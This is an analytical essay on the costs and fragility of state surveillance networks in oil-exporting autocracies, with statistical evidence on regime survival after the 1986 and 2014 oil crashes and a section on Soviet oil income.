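Several African and Latin American oil exporters bought their surveillance systems from Chinese companies, often with loans from Chinese state banks:

| Country and year | System | Supplier | Price | Financing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2010 | About 2,000 cameras and a police communications network | ZTE | $470m | Chinese state loan for 85% |
| Venezuela, 2013 | 30,000 cameras planned for 16 cities | CEIEC | $1.2bn | Agreement with China |
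| Equatorial Guinea, 2019 | Cameras at sites including the presidential palace and airport | CNTIC, with Huawei | $82.7m | Chinese state bank loan for 85% |
| Angola, 2021 | Second phase of police camera centres | CEIEC and Huawei | Loan of $79.7m | Chinese state loan |

Venezuela made the largest purchase. Azpúrua and Puyosa put it at $1.2 billion. According to Diario La Voz, the interior minister of the time told reporters it would cost about $1.06 billion. At the 2013 oil price, $1.2 billion was worth about 12 million barrels, roughly a week of the country's exports.

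Angola began later. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $79.7 million loan for Phase 2*, an entry in an American database of Chinese lending, links the first phase to a possible $243 million contract with CEIEC, but its compilers are unsure of the details. Jessica Ferreira reports that President João Lourenço has since approved a $273.5 million contract with another Chinese company, Kedacom, for equipment, software and infrastructure. The government had first awarded it to a different Chinese consortium. Angola could therefore change suppliers and still buy from China. The network has more than 1,200 cameras, 955 of them in Luanda, according to official figures in Menos Fios, an Angolan technology site. The police promised another 1,300 for the capital, according to the newspaper O País.

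The Gulf states have more choice. In 2019 IBM, Hikvision and Huawei were all marketing video analysis in the United Arab Emirates, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facial Recognition Technology Is Facing A Huge Backlash In The US*. Dubai's police were starting a programme that year called Oyoon, Arabic for "eyes", to spread face recognition across the city. Dubai earns little from oil, since most of the federation's oil belongs to neighbouring Abu Dhabi, but the federation as a whole is a major oil exporter with large savings.

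Equatorial Guinea and Angola bought their systems after the 2014 crash, when both were earning less from oil. Chinese credit let them buy cameras they might not have been able to pay for in cash. Some governments have repaid such debts in oil. *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador*, published by UNAM, Mexico's national university, describes a February 2011 agreement in which China financed Ecuador's surveillance system in exchange for oil. If such a debt is set in dollars, the government must deliver twice as many barrels when the oil price halves.

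### Whom the government has to pay

According to AidData's *China Construction Bank provides $70.3 million loan for Video Surveillance Project*, the bank lent Equatorial Guinea 85 per cent of the contract price for 15 years, leaving the government to pay the other $12.4 million itself. The bank also charged fees, and a Chinese state insurer covered the loan. Interest started at about 4.9 per cent, or $3.4 million in a full year, and the rate rises and falls with dollar interest rates. The government's interest payments could therefore increase in a year when the oil price fell.

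The money may hardly enter the buyer's country. Nigeria Housing Market's *Federal Government Faces Transparency Questions Over $460m Abuja CCTV Contract* reports that, according to Nigeria's finance ministry, payments to ZTE went through the Bank of China's branch in Shenzhen.

Software can come with the equipment or as a separate service. Guayaquil leases its system, so one contract covers installation, upkeep, replacement cameras and analysis. Venezuela talked to Synesis, a Belarusian company, about software that recognises faces and detects crowds. Azpúrua and Puyosa could not establish whether Venezuela bought it, but the EU's asylum agency (EUAA) cites reports that Belarus supplied it. A government with a permanent licence can keep using old software without paying for updates, but one with a subscription loses the software if it stops paying.

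Recordings are stored either on the government's own servers or in a company's data centre. The Canadian security company Genetec surveyed more than 150 security professionals in Saudi Arabia, and 13 per cent used cloud systems, against 7 per cent across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The survey covers security managers in general, so it is only a rough guide to police practice. A foreign cloud company could cut off a customer within days, while a government's own servers would keep running until they failed. Cameras and servers also need electricity, and more than half of Angolans had no reliable supply in 2022, according to World Bank data in Observa China's *A new "Angolan model"*.

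Local technicians earn local currency, and there can be many of them. A centre in Angola's Huíla province has 39 cameras and 105 employees working round the clock, according to Menos Fios, although they also handle emergency calls. Foreign engineers do some of the specialist work. In Venezuela the Chinese suppliers maintain the network, according to a memo that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, prepared for a human rights commission in Congress.

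The equipment also wears out. Angola's second phase, which began in 2024 and will take six years, includes new equipment for the four centres of the first phase, which had started only about five years earlier, according to *Second phase of CISP includes updating of the entire system* (2025), from the state news agency ANGOP. If equipment lasts five or six years, a government has to replace a fifth or a sixth of it every year just to maintain what it has. Spare parts come mostly from the foreign manufacturer, so a government short of dollars may have to strip some cameras to repair others. Ecuador's emergency service is an example of late replacement. Its 13-year-old platform was failing and it had moved staff from the cameras to the phones, according to operators in Primicias' *ECU-911 registra desborde de llamadas tras retiro de central de emergencias*.

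| Part of the bill | Who receives the money | Currency | If payments stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Foreign contractor and bank | Mostly dollars | New credit stops, but installed cameras keep working |
| Software | Foreign company | Mostly dollars | Subscriptions end; permanent licences go without updates |
| Storage | Foreign cloud company, or local staff and power suppliers | Dollars or local | The cloud closes; the government's own servers wear out |
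| Technicians | Local employees and foreign engineers | Local and dollars | Employees leave; faults take longer to repair |
| Replacements | Foreign manufacturers | Mostly dollars | The network shrinks over several years |

Most of these costs stay the same in dollars when the local currency falls. A network that still works after a year of unpaid bills may not work as well after five.

### Networks that stopped working

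Nigeria is the clearest case of an oil-funded government that let its cameras fail. It signed the ZTE contract in 2010, and ZTE finished the work about two years later. The network then lay idle for years because it cost so much to run and maintain, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer's credit*. Vandals damaged it, and motorists knocked down many of the cameras. A House of Representatives committee found that only 40 of 1,000 cameras in Abuja worked, according to BusinessDay's *…as developed nations record progress on crime reduction, prosecution with surveillance*. Fortune (2016) reported that the project had come to almost nothing.

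The timing does not fit well with the oil price crash as the cause of the failure. The system was idle soon after completion, before the price fell, and AidData does not link its failure to the crash. The debt was also small for Nigeria. Between 2018 and 2020 the country repaid about $31 million of the loan a year, and with interest the yearly payment was worth less than half a day of its oil output. The House committee accused three former ministers of mismanaging the money for installing and maintaining the cameras. The crash may have made a rescue less likely, but Nigeria had stopped looking after the system while it was still earning well from oil. It kept repaying the bank for cameras that did not work, and the last instalment is due in 2030.

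Venezuela's network was also far below its planned size in June 2025, with about one working camera for every eight the government had promised in 2013. The country's oil income had collapsed in between, so unpaid bills are a plausible explanation, but Azpúrua and Puyosa do not report any, and bad planning, theft or sanctions could have had the same result. The network's rapid growth in the second half of 2025 also does not fit a simple shortage of money. That November, Cabello told mayors to press private businesses to turn their cameras towards the street, which would add to the state's network at the businesses' expense.

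Sanctions have not shut down the Venezuelan network. The United States sanctioned CEIEC in 2020 for helping the government watch its opponents, but the company kept operating in the country. The network came under greater threat after American special forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and Washington told his successor, Delcy Rodríguez, to cut ties with China. Azpúrua and Puyosa expect that expelling the Chinese companies would badly disrupt the network. Foreign pressure can therefore deprive a ruler of machines he has already paid for.

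### Whether machines are cheaper than people

Machines are cheaper than police officers for watching people. London's contract for fixed cameras is worth about £263,000 and covers supply, installation and upkeep for a year. The police previously used vans, which need officers to staff them. Checking every face in a busy street would take many constables, and they would remember few of the faces on their list.

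The saving is smaller in a country with low wages. Venezuela's $1.2 billion system, spread over ten years, costs $120 million a year before upkeep. By the same assumptions as before, 30,000 cameras would need 7,500 watchers, who would cost $45 million a year at $6,000 each. Software that replaced all of them would therefore save well under half of what the system costs. The ruler would get a great deal of information for the extra money, but he would still need the police who make the arrests, so his payroll would hardly shrink.

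Wages are much higher in the Gulf, so the saving there could be large. But Daoud's point about Iraq, that government salaries distribute the oil income, also applies to police salaries. A ruler who replaced 50,000 policemen with machines would take away 50,000 families' share of that income. He might save money but create the sort of grievance that the salaries exist to prevent.

Cameras could reduce the need for force in two other ways, the first of which is by making people afraid. Activists in Caracas told Azpúrua and Puyosa that since 2024 many people had held smaller meetings, changed locations often and stayed out of public view. This evidence comes from interviews and informal polls. Fear also has limits. On 12 February 2026, with the cameras still working, students held the largest demonstrations since the crackdown of August 2024.

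The other way is to arrest people one at a time. Moscow's police detained past protesters before a holiday, without having to face a crowd. A few officers can stop some protests from forming if they arrest the right people. This makes a small, well-paid force more useful to a ruler in a price crash, because he can leave other security men unpaid and rely less on those who might refuse orders. The method works against known organisers, but in a sudden bread riot by people who have never protested before, the police have no list of faces for the software to search for.

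### Operators and engineers

The people who run the machines can refuse as well. Primicias' *El ECU 911 asegura que 16.000 cámaras de vigilancia de Guayaquil* (2024) reports that in September 2024 Ecuador's national emergency service claimed Guayaquil's municipal security company had blocked 16,000 cameras. The national government and the mayor were political rivals. Primicias' *Telconet asegura que no ha bloqueado cámaras de videovigilancia de Guayaquil* reports that Telconet, which supplied the cameras, denied ever blocking them, and nobody has shown that the blockade happened. The national service took over the system within a day, so if operators did withhold it, they caused the government very little trouble.

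Chacao, an opposition-run district of Caracas, gives clearer evidence that operators control what the state can see. Operators in its control room have switched off cameras during raids by military counter-intelligence officers so that no recording would exist. They could presumably also do this against the security services, at least until someone noticed.

Some people also refuse on grounds of conscience. In 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that later developed Lavender, publicly refused to take part in operations against Palestinians. The unit carried on without them, which would be harder for a country with only a handful of engineers. A ruler can also use the machines to monitor the people who operate them. Dubai's new police car has a camera that checks whether its driver is fit for duty.

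Foreign staff can all leave at once on orders from someone other than the ruler. Nearly 2,000 Cubans, some of whose compatriots had advised Venezuela's security services, reportedly left the country in the weeks after Maduro's capture. The cameras stayed, and Rodríguez used them as Maduro had. On 21 January police fixed a camera to the roof of a riot vehicle and pointed it at the tents where relatives of political prisoners were sleeping. Such equipment is useful to whoever takes over a government, so a ruler cannot count on it to hinder his replacement.

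## What happened to oil exporters as a group after 1986 and 2014

Police had no cameras that could recognise faces in 1986, so people did all the enforcing when oil prices crashed that year. Most oil-funded rulers kept power, and those who lost it did so years later. Benjamin Smith's *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999* (2004), the main statistical study of the episode, covers 107 developing countries, 19 of them heavy oil exporters.

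### Smith's study of the bust

Smith asked whether oil made regime failure, protest and civil war more or less likely, and whether the boom of the 1970s or the bust after 1985 changed the answer. Like Ross, he measured oil dependence as oil exports divided by GDP. He counted a regime as failed if its score on Polity, a scale from full autocracy to full democracy, moved by three or more points in either direction within three years. He measured protest by yearly counts of events such as demonstrations and riots. He measured the bust by multiplying a country's oil dependence by the number of years since the price collapsed, so the variable is zero for a country without oil and grows every year for an exporter.

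Regimes with oil lasted longer than regimes without it. The coefficient of oil dependence on regime failure is −6.606, so the odds of failure in a given year are about 86 per cent lower for a country whose oil exports are worth 30 per cent of GDP than for a similar country with no oil. Oil exporters also had less protest and fewer civil wars.

Heavy exporters saw more protest as the bust went on, as one would expect when governments cut wages and subsidies. The coefficient of the bust variable on protest is 0.215, significant at the 1 per cent level. Smith found no significant effect of the bust on regime failure or civil war, and concluded that oil regimes had survived the loss of much of their income.

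He also tested whether repression explained their durability, as Ross had suggested. When he added a measure of repression to the model, oil still had its effect. He suggested instead that some leaders had used their windfalls to build state institutions and political organisations, such as ruling parties with local branches, and that these held the regime together when oil prices fell.

The test of repression is crude, though. According to *Comment on Benjamin Smith (2004)* (Hlavac 2010), Smith controlled for how authoritarian each regime was. Such a measure would treat two equally authoritarian governments alike even if one had a large, well-paid police force and the other a small, unpaid one. So Smith's study cannot show whether rulers survived the bust because they kept paying their enforcers.

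### How fast oil's protection may have faded

The coefficient of Smith's bust variable is positive (0.577, with a standard error of 0.328), which points towards more regime failures. It is significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent, so describing it as "no significant effect" makes the result sound more reassuring for rulers than it is.

Smith did not work out what this coefficient would mean if it were right, but the sum is simple. Each year of the bust takes 0.577 away from the 6.606 of protection that oil gave before, so the protection reaches zero after about 11 years, around 1997. For a country whose oil exports stay at 30 per cent of GDP, the odds of failure compared with a country without oil would develop like this:

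| Year | Odds of regime failure, compared with a similar country without oil |
|---|---|
| Before the bust | 86% lower |
| 1990 | 67% lower |
| 1995 | 22% lower |
| 1999 | 56% higher |

The estimate is too imprecise to support the dates in this table. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07, which would mean oil never stopped protecting rulers, to 1.22, which would mean it stopped after five or six years. The data cover 19 heavy exporters over 14 years of bust, or 266 yearly observations, with perhaps a dozen regime failures among them, so two or three more or fewer failures would change the result a good deal. Still, the estimate fits a slow loss of protection at least as well as no loss. Hlavac interpreted it as no loss and advised policymakers not to treat sharp changes in the oil price as a sign that a regime is about to change, which is sound advice for the first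 few years of a crash but doubtful for the tenth.

The study may also understate the danger because a fall in the oil price reduces the share of oil exports in GDP. If a country exports oil worth 40 in an economy of 100 and the price halves, it exports 20 in an economy of 80, and its oil dependence drops from 40 to 25 per cent. By Smith's main coefficient, that drop multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.7, in addition to any effect of the bust variable. But much of that coefficient may come from differences between countries, such as Kuwait and Bolivia, which may not predict how the odds change within one country, such as Kuwait between 1985 and 1987.

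The study leaves out Iraq, Angola and Qatar. Iraq and Angola were at war for much of the period and Qatar is small, but all three depended on oil, and in all three the same party or family still ruled in 1999. Their absence probably makes the bust look somewhat more dangerous than it was.

Hlavac, then a master's student at Georgetown University, raised three further objections, though he did not rerun the model. First, a country that exports plenty of oil but has also built up other industries scores low on oil dependence, so he would have preferred to use the value of the oil still in the ground. Second, he thought instability might cause oil dependence, because investors avoid unstable countries and leave them with little besides oil. That bias would make oil states look less stable than oil makes them, so correcting it should strengthen Smith's main finding. The opposite bias is also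 possible, since a civil war can shut the wells and make a failing state look like one without oil. Third, Polity gives middling scores to countries where factions fight each other, so part of the link between half-democracies and civil war is there by definition.

### What counts as a failure

The choice of Polity matters more for regime failure than Hlavac noticed. The political scientists Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes compared Polity with their own list of the dates on which autocratic regimes ended. The online appendix to their article, *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2013), lists 79 cases in which Polity records a failure although the same autocratic regime stayed in power. In 59 of them, even the leader stayed. The 79 cases include Algeria in 1989, Gabon in 1990, Angola in 1991 and Cameroon in 1992, all oil exporters in the middle of the bust. Their rulers had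 allowed opposition parties or contested elections, which changed the Polity score, but had stayed in power.

Polity also misses 57 cases in which one autocratic regime replaced another, because the score hardly changed. These include Gaddafi's overthrow of the Libyan king in 1969 and the military takeover in Nigeria in 1993.

Smith's bust coefficient may therefore mix up overthrows with concessions that kept a ruler in power. Some of the "failures" after 1986 were such concessions, and some real overthrows do not appear. Multiparty politics also spread through much of Africa and Eastern Europe between 1989 and 1992, in countries with and without oil. Because the bust variable grows with each year after 1985, it can pick up some of that change unless the model accounts for it separately.

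Among sizeable oil exporters, the list compiled by Wright and colleagues records the end of regimes in the Soviet Union and Congo-Brazzaville in 1991, Algeria in 1992, Nigeria in 1993 and again in 1999, and Indonesia in 1999. It has no such entry after 1986 for Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Oman, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Gabon or Angola. The first regimes fell five years after the price crash, by which time governments had used up savings, borrowed abroad and cut spending several times. Gulf monarchies with few citizens had more to spend on each of them than Nigeria did, which probably explains some of the difference between the two groups.

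### Who overthrows a ruler when oil income falls

Wright and colleagues used the list to study who takes over when an autocratic regime falls, which Smith's data could not show. Their sample has 4,138 yearly observations of autocratic rule in 114 countries between 1947 and 2007. In an average year, an autocratic regime had a 2.4 per cent chance of losing power to another autocracy and a 2.2 per cent chance of giving way to democracy.

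They also split oil income into two parts, which answers the question about Kuwait and Bolivia. One part is a country's average oil income per head over the whole period, which shows how oil-rich countries differ from others. The other is how far its income in a given year was above or below that average, which shows what happens to one country as its income rises and falls. The two parts give different results:

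| | Democracy takes over | Another autocracy takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with more oil income on average | Less likely | No clear difference |
| Years in which a country earns more than its own average | No clear difference | Less likely |

The bottom row suggests that when a country's oil income falls, the ruler should worry about a rival general, faction or clan, and that the fall does not in itself bring democracy closer. Automated enforcement would help him least against such rivals.

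The effect is modest. Wright and colleagues use the logarithm of oil income, and its coefficient for takeover by another autocracy is −0.347, so halving oil income multiplies the odds of such a takeover by about 1.27. That would raise a yearly risk of 2.4 per cent to 3.0 per cent, and the risk over ten years from about 22 to about 26 per cent. Losing four fifths of the income would raise the yearly risk to about 4 per cent. These figures rely on the model's untested assumption that a fall in income raises the risk as much as an equal rise lowers it.

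The result holds up reasonably well. It is about the same when the model includes the world oil price, and somewhat weaker when the model averages oil income over several earlier years, which suits countries that save in good years and spend in bad ones. Political trouble might also cause the drop in oil income, so Wright and colleagues replaced actual income with the part predicted by oil reserves five years earlier, since a coup in 1990 cannot change the reserves of 1985. The estimate stayed close to its former size but was no longer significant at the 10 per cent level. The effect seems to be concentrated in a regime's first ten years, although a formal test did not confirm this. If that is right, the Saudi royal family would have less to fear from a crash than a regime that took power five years ago.

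Wright and colleagues also found that oil income increases military spending in dictatorships. They suggest that the money deters coups because well-paid and well-equipped officers have less reason to overthrow the ruler. They do not show that this is how oil protects rulers. Smith found that repression did not account for oil's effect, but the two findings are compatible because a regime can buy its officers' goodwill without doing much to repress protesters.

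### Whether oil causes autocracy at all

These results rest on the assumption that oil has some effect on politics, which Haber and Menaldo had questioned after comparing each country with its own past. In one of their tests, oil even seemed to make changes from autocracy to democracy more likely.

Wright and colleagues reran that test. With all 165 countries and an ordinary model, oil income goes with less democratisation (an estimate of −1.02). But Haber and Menaldo's method uses only countries that changed at some point, so it drops the 85 that never did. This alone moves the estimate to 0.25. Allowing for each country's own starting level raises it to 1.33, which is statistically significant and has the opposite sign to the first estimate. Many of the dropped countries are rich in oil and have never been democratic. If oil keeps autocracies in place, these are the countries where it worked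 best.

Haber and Menaldo also measured oil income in dollars, which gives a very rich exporter far more weight than a middling one. If oil income is measured in logarithms instead, the estimate shrinks to almost nothing. It also loses its statistical significance if the model covers only years of autocracy, when democratisation is possible, instead of combining a country's democratic and autocratic years. With all these changes and a few smaller ones made together, the estimate is −0.02.

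So rising oil income neither helps nor hinders democratisation within a country, and here Wright and colleagues agree with Haber and Menaldo's main claim. They still disagree about the comparison between countries. Oil-rich countries are less democratic on average, which may be because of oil or something else they share, such as monarchy, a colonial past or their region. A method that compares each country only with itself removes such lasting differences, but it also removes any lasting effect of oil. Statistics of this kind will probably not settle the matter, because few countries gain or lose oil at random.

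The dispute matters more for the theory of the rentier state than for a ruler in a price crash, who only has to keep the power he already has. Work by Wright and colleagues supports the view that losing oil income endangers his rule but is far from certain to end it.

### Rulers after 2014

Smith's data end in 1999 and Wright and colleagues' data end in 2007, so neither study covers the 2014 crash. A simple count gives a rough idea of how autocracies fared in it. Nan Tian, an economist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), followed 15 oil exporters through the crash. Ten were autocracies when it began: Algeria, Angola, Azerbaijan, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan and Venezuela. By the end of 2019, none of the ten regimes had lost power to a rival group or to democracy. Algeria, Angola and Kazakhstan had new presidents, but the same army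 or party was still in control.

At the average rate in the data of Wright and colleagues, 4.6 per cent a year for both kinds of change together, two or three failures would be expected among ten regimes over five years. The chance of seeing none is about one in ten, so the lack of failures could be luck. It could also be because autocratic regimes with oil are sturdier than average. Either way, there is no sign that the crash made them much more fragile. Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir did fall in 2019 after years of economic trouble, but that trouble had more to do with losing most of the country's oil wells when South Sudan became independent in 2011 than with the fall in price.

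### Military budgets after 2014

If oil protects rulers by paying for the army, the 2014 crash should have weakened them by shrinking the army's budget. Many oil exporters did cut military spending. SIPRI, which compiles the most complete international figures on such spending, reported that it fell in 2015 by 64 per cent in Venezuela and 42 per cent in Angola. In 2016 it fell by another 56 per cent in Venezuela, 54 per cent in South Sudan, 36 per cent in both Azerbaijan and Iraq, and 30 per cent, or $25.8 billion, in Saudi Arabia (SIPRI 2017). Thirteen of the 15 countries with the steepest falls that year exported oil.

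Other exporters did not cut military spending. Algeria, Azerbaijan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam all spent more in 2015 than in 2014, mostly because they were fighting or expected to, and Saudi spending would have fallen without the $5.3 billion cost of its war in Yemen. In 2016 Algeria, Iran, Kuwait and Norway kept to their spending plans. Russia's spending rose again that year, but according to SIPRI this was largely because the government paid off old debts to arms manufacturers in one go. Arrears can therefore make military spending look too low when they build up and too high when they are paid off.

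Two SIPRI yearbooks follow the same countries further. The figures for 2014 to 2016 below come from Tian, in *Oil price shocks and military expenditure*, and the rest from Tian and Lopes da Silva, in *Debt, oil price and military expenditure*, published a year later:

| Country | Military spending, 2014–16 | Military spending, 2014–17 | Government debt as a share of GDP, 2014 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
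| Algeria | +7% | +2% | 8% and 18% |
| Angola | −48% | −61% | 41% and 65% |
| Azerbaijan | −30% | −19% | 14% and 46% |
| Iran | +23% | +37% | 12% and 32% |
| Iraq | −12% | +5% | 32% and 64% |
| Kazakhstan | −17% | −20% | 49% and 56% |
| Kuwait | +12% | +14% | 8% and 27% |
| Nigeria | −1% | −10% | 12% and 21% |
| Russia | +14% | −8% | 16% and 17% |
| Saudi Arabia | −26% | −19% | 2% and 17% |
| South Sudan | −63% | −90% | 35% and 40% (2016) |
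| Venezuela | −80% | −51% | No figures |

The Venezuelan row shows that some of these numbers are unreliable. Venezuela's military spending cannot have fallen by 80 per cent over two years and by only 51 per cent over three unless it more than doubled in 2017. The figures conflict because the two yearbooks convert bolívars into dollars at the prices and exchange rates of different years. The earlier one puts Venezuela's spending in 2014 at $11.7 billion and the later one at $535 million. Spending clearly fell, but the size of the fall depends on the exchange rate used.

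Inflation caused much of the fall in military spending in the two worst cases. In 2016 Venezuela's military budget rose by 158 per cent in bolívars, and South Sudan's by 76 per cent in its own pounds. In real terms they fell by 56 and 54 per cent, which implies that prices had risen almost sixfold in Venezuela and almost fourfold in South Sudan. A Venezuelan soldier whose wages rose as fast as the budget was still paid every month, but he could buy less than half of what he had bought a year earlier.

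Most governments in the group did not let things go that far. Tian and Lopes da Silva calculate that the military budgets of the 15 exporters fell by an average of 16 per cent between 2014 and 2017, while the price of oil fell by more than 45 per cent. The group's combined military spending fell by only about 11 per cent, because Saudi Arabia and Russia, the two largest spenders, cut less than Angola or South Sudan. Governments made up much of the lost oil revenue by borrowing and drawing on reserves. Tian and Lopes da Silva put the average increase in debt relative to GDP at 154 per cent, but Saudi Arabia, which started with almost no debt, accounts for a large part of that. Without it, the average increase over the three years is still about 90 per cent.

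Most governments also did not cut spending in earnest until 2016, well over a year after the price began to fall, because they set their budgets once a year and could borrow easily at first. Angola and Ecuador, which had less room to borrow, started in 2015. Algeria, Iran, Iraq and Kuwait, all in or near a war, spent more on their armies in 2017 than in 2014, and their debts rose faster than those of most countries that made cuts.

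### Soldiers' pay, arms and police

Military spending can fall sharply without soldiers going unpaid. SIPRI's figures include salaries and benefits, fuel and other running costs, weapons, buildings, research and administration. Suppose a government spends $4 billion a year on its army, with $2 billion for pay, $1.2 billion for weapons and $0.8 billion for everything else. If it buys no weapons for a year and halves the last item, military spending falls by 40 per cent, about as much as Angola's did in 2015, without any cut in pay.

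Governments have good reasons to cut weapons purchases before wages. A ruler can postpone a contract for fighter jets by writing to the manufacturer, which has no soldiers in the capital to threaten him. Postponing it also saves dollars, which the government does not need for wages. Some exporters, including Algeria, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, kept buying. All three were large arms importers between 2013 and 2017, and their debts rose steeply, so they seem to have borrowed to buy weapons instead of giving them up.

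Police spending may not fall at all. In most countries the police, the intelligence services and many of the forces that break up demonstrations belong to an interior ministry or the ruler's own office, so SIPRI's figures include them only in part or not at all. Their budgets are mostly wages, with few expensive purchases to postpone. The ruler also needs these forces more after a crash, because fighter jets are no use against protests, which Smith found increased after 1986. If the government in the example also spent $1 billion on its police and raised that to $1.2 billion after the crash, its published military spending would still fall by 40 per cent, while its police spending rose by 20 per cent.

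This is only an account of what can happen, because SIPRI has no matching series for police budgets and many oil-funded governments keep theirs secret. Angola may be an example. Its military spending fell by 61 per cent between 2014 and 2017, and within a few years it was building police camera centres with Chinese loans. The army had little to do after the civil war ended in 2002, while the police had a large and growing capital to watch.

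The rulers of the 15 exporters did not generally put the military first in their budgets. Its share of government spending fell in ten of the countries between 2014 and 2016. In eight of those ten it fell by more than the shares of health and education, which in most cases rose. In Angola the military went from 9.3 to 7.2 per cent of the budget, while education went from 6.2 to 7.7 per cent. The eight include Mexico and Ecuador, which have elected governments, but also Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. The other two, Nigeria and South Sudan, were each fighting a rebellion.

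Tian does not claim that the oil price caused the shift, since three years are too few to distinguish its effect from a longer trend. The shift may partly reflect what each budget pays for. Schools, hospitals and the police spend most of their money on staff, while an army spends a good deal on equipment. A government that cuts equipment and protects salaries across all budgets will appear to favour teachers over soldiers, although it has treated their pay alike.

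After 2014, governments found it easier to postpone spending on equipment than on wages, so an automated force would be more exposed to delays in funding than a human one. A ruler could manage for a year or two with the machines he already had, but the slump in prices lasted longer than the expected life of the equipment in Angola's police centres.

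## The Soviet Union, 1985 to 1991: oil income, foreign loans and the use of force

The Soviet Union had far more soldiers than any other oil exporter whose regime fell after the 1986 crash. It lived mainly on what its own people produced, so it was not a rentier state in Beblawi's sense. But oil and gas made up about four fifths of its exports in the 1980s (Ermolaev 2017, *The Formation and Evolution of the Soviet Union's Oil and Gas Dependence*). When the price fell, the government borrowed abroad, and one influential account holds that the lenders then kept it from using its army. If that is right, it is the clearest case of lenders gaining power over a ruler, one of the four ways a price crash can hurt him.

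### Gaidar's account

The account comes from Yegor Gaidar, an economist who was acting prime minister of Russia in 1992. He summarised it in *The Soviet Collapse*, a lecture published in 2007. Stalin's forced collectivisation had ruined Soviet farming. From the late 1960s to the late 1980s the state collected about 65 million tons of grain a year while the cities grew, so the government bought the rest abroad. Ermolaev reports that grain imports rose from about 2 million tons in 1970 to 44 million in 1985. Few foreigners wanted Soviet machinery, so the government paid for the grain with oil from western Siberia. When bread ran short, Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin would telephone the head of the Siberian oil industry and ask for another three million tons of oil.

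On 13 September 1985 the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, announced that his country would stop protecting the oil price. Saudi output rose fourfold within six months, and Gaidar puts the Soviet loss at about $20 billion a year. He thinks the leadership had three ways to adjust. It could make its Eastern European allies pay for their oil in hard currency (money accepted abroad), which would have meant giving up the empire it had won in 1945. It could cut food imports, which would have meant wartime rationing. Or it could cut the arms industry, on which many towns depended. The leadership did none of these and borrowed instead.

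The banks stopped lending in 1989. Moscow tried to bring 300 of them together for one large loan, but only five were willing, and they would have lent a twentieth of what it needed. Only Western governments were left to borrow from, and Gaidar says Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, needed at least $100 billion from them. They would not have lent it to a government that was shooting demonstrators. Gaidar uses this to explain why Soviet troops let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, and why Gorbachev did not hold the Baltic republics by force in January 1991. He also argues that the hardliners behind the August 1991 coup would still have had no grain and no credit even if they had found a division willing to crush the crowds in Moscow.

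### The loss in dollars

Gaidar's $20 billion looks too high. The CIA's *USSR* (1986), written that May, estimated that all Soviet exports for hard currency had earned $27 billion in 1985 and expected oil and gas earnings to fall by $6–7 billion in 1986. By its figures, the country produced about 12 million barrels of oil a day and used about 9 million, which left some 3 million for export, nearly half of it to Eastern Europe. Brent fell by $14 a barrel between 1985 and 1986, so even if every exported barrel had sold at the world price, the loss on oil would have been about $15 billion. Gaidar does not explain his figure. He may have adjusted it for inflation, or measured the fall from the price peak of 1980.

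The smaller loss was still serious. Moscow sold mostly in dollars and bought mostly in other currencies, so the falling dollar further reduced what it could buy. The CIA expected the value of what the Soviet Union could import to fall by a third, from $27 billion a year to $18 billion, for the rest of the decade. Oil was also becoming harder to extract. Ermolaev quotes an estimate that the Soviet oil industry raised its investment by 31 per cent in 1986 for 3 per cent more oil. Ermolaev also quotes an estimate that an extra barrel cost about $15 to produce and sold for $14, which would leave no rent.

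But the government had more choices in 1986 than Gaidar allows. It was spending about $10 billion a year of hard currency on farm products, so it could not have cut food imports by $20 billion, as his second option supposes. It also had no need to, because it held about 2,800 tons of gold and could still borrow cheaply. At $15 a barrel, his first option would have brought in $7.7 billion a year from the 1.4 million barrels a day that Eastern Europe took, more than the CIA thought Moscow would lose. However, the Eastern Europeans were short of dollars too, and the CIA thought large cuts in their oil might destabilise them.

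The CIA also judged that Soviet leaders disliked depending on Western banks and would not borrow heavily for long. Three years later they were asking Western governments for help. The fall in the oil price was one cause, but domestic policy contributed at least as much.

### The loss in roubles

Dollars bought grain, but soldiers and teachers received roubles. In *Evaluation of Economic Performance under Gorbachev*, Tabata (1989) estimated how much the budget gained from foreign trade. State trading organisations bought oil cheaply at home, sold it at world prices, and resold imported goods to Soviet customers at a markup. He set these earnings beside the tax on alcohol, which Gorbachev had cut into with a campaign against drinking that began in May 1985:

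| Billion roubles | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings from foreign trade | 59.1 | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Tax on alcohol | 36.4 | 32.9 | 27.3 |
| Total budget revenue | 376.7 | 390.6 | 419.5 |

In 1986, the year of the crash, foreign trade brought in as much revenue as it had in 1984, while revenue from the alcohol tax had fallen by a quarter. One reason trade revenue held up is that Eastern Europe paid for oil at the average world price of the previous five years, so its price fell slowly. But Eastern Europe paid in goods, which helped the rouble budget but could not be used to pay for Canadian wheat.

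In *Russia Blames Oil Prices, Ignores Real Problems* (2014), the historian Chris Miller puts the Soviet budget's losses from alcohol and from oil at roughly 15 billion roubles each. He says that liquor sales fell by 80 per cent in the first year of the anti-alcohol campaign, far more than Tabata's estimate of 25 per cent over two years, so his figure for lost alcohol tax is probably too high. By either set of figures, the budget lost at least as much from alcohol as from oil.

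Lower revenue from foreign trade and the loss of alcohol tax together explain only about a third of the growth in the Soviet budget deficit. According to the CIA's *USSR* (1988), the deficit grew from 11 billion roubles in 1984 to 64 billion in 1987, or from 1.4 to 7.4 per cent of national output. Gorbachev said that revenue from foreign trade had fallen by 9 billion roubles, and Tabata's table shows a loss of alcohol tax of about the same size. The rest of the increase came mainly from higher investment, which Gorbachev had pushed for, and from food subsidies. Subsidies for meat and dairy products alone cost about 60 billion roubles, nearly as much as the whole deficit. By 1990, Miller writes, price subsidies had reached 15 per cent of GDP.

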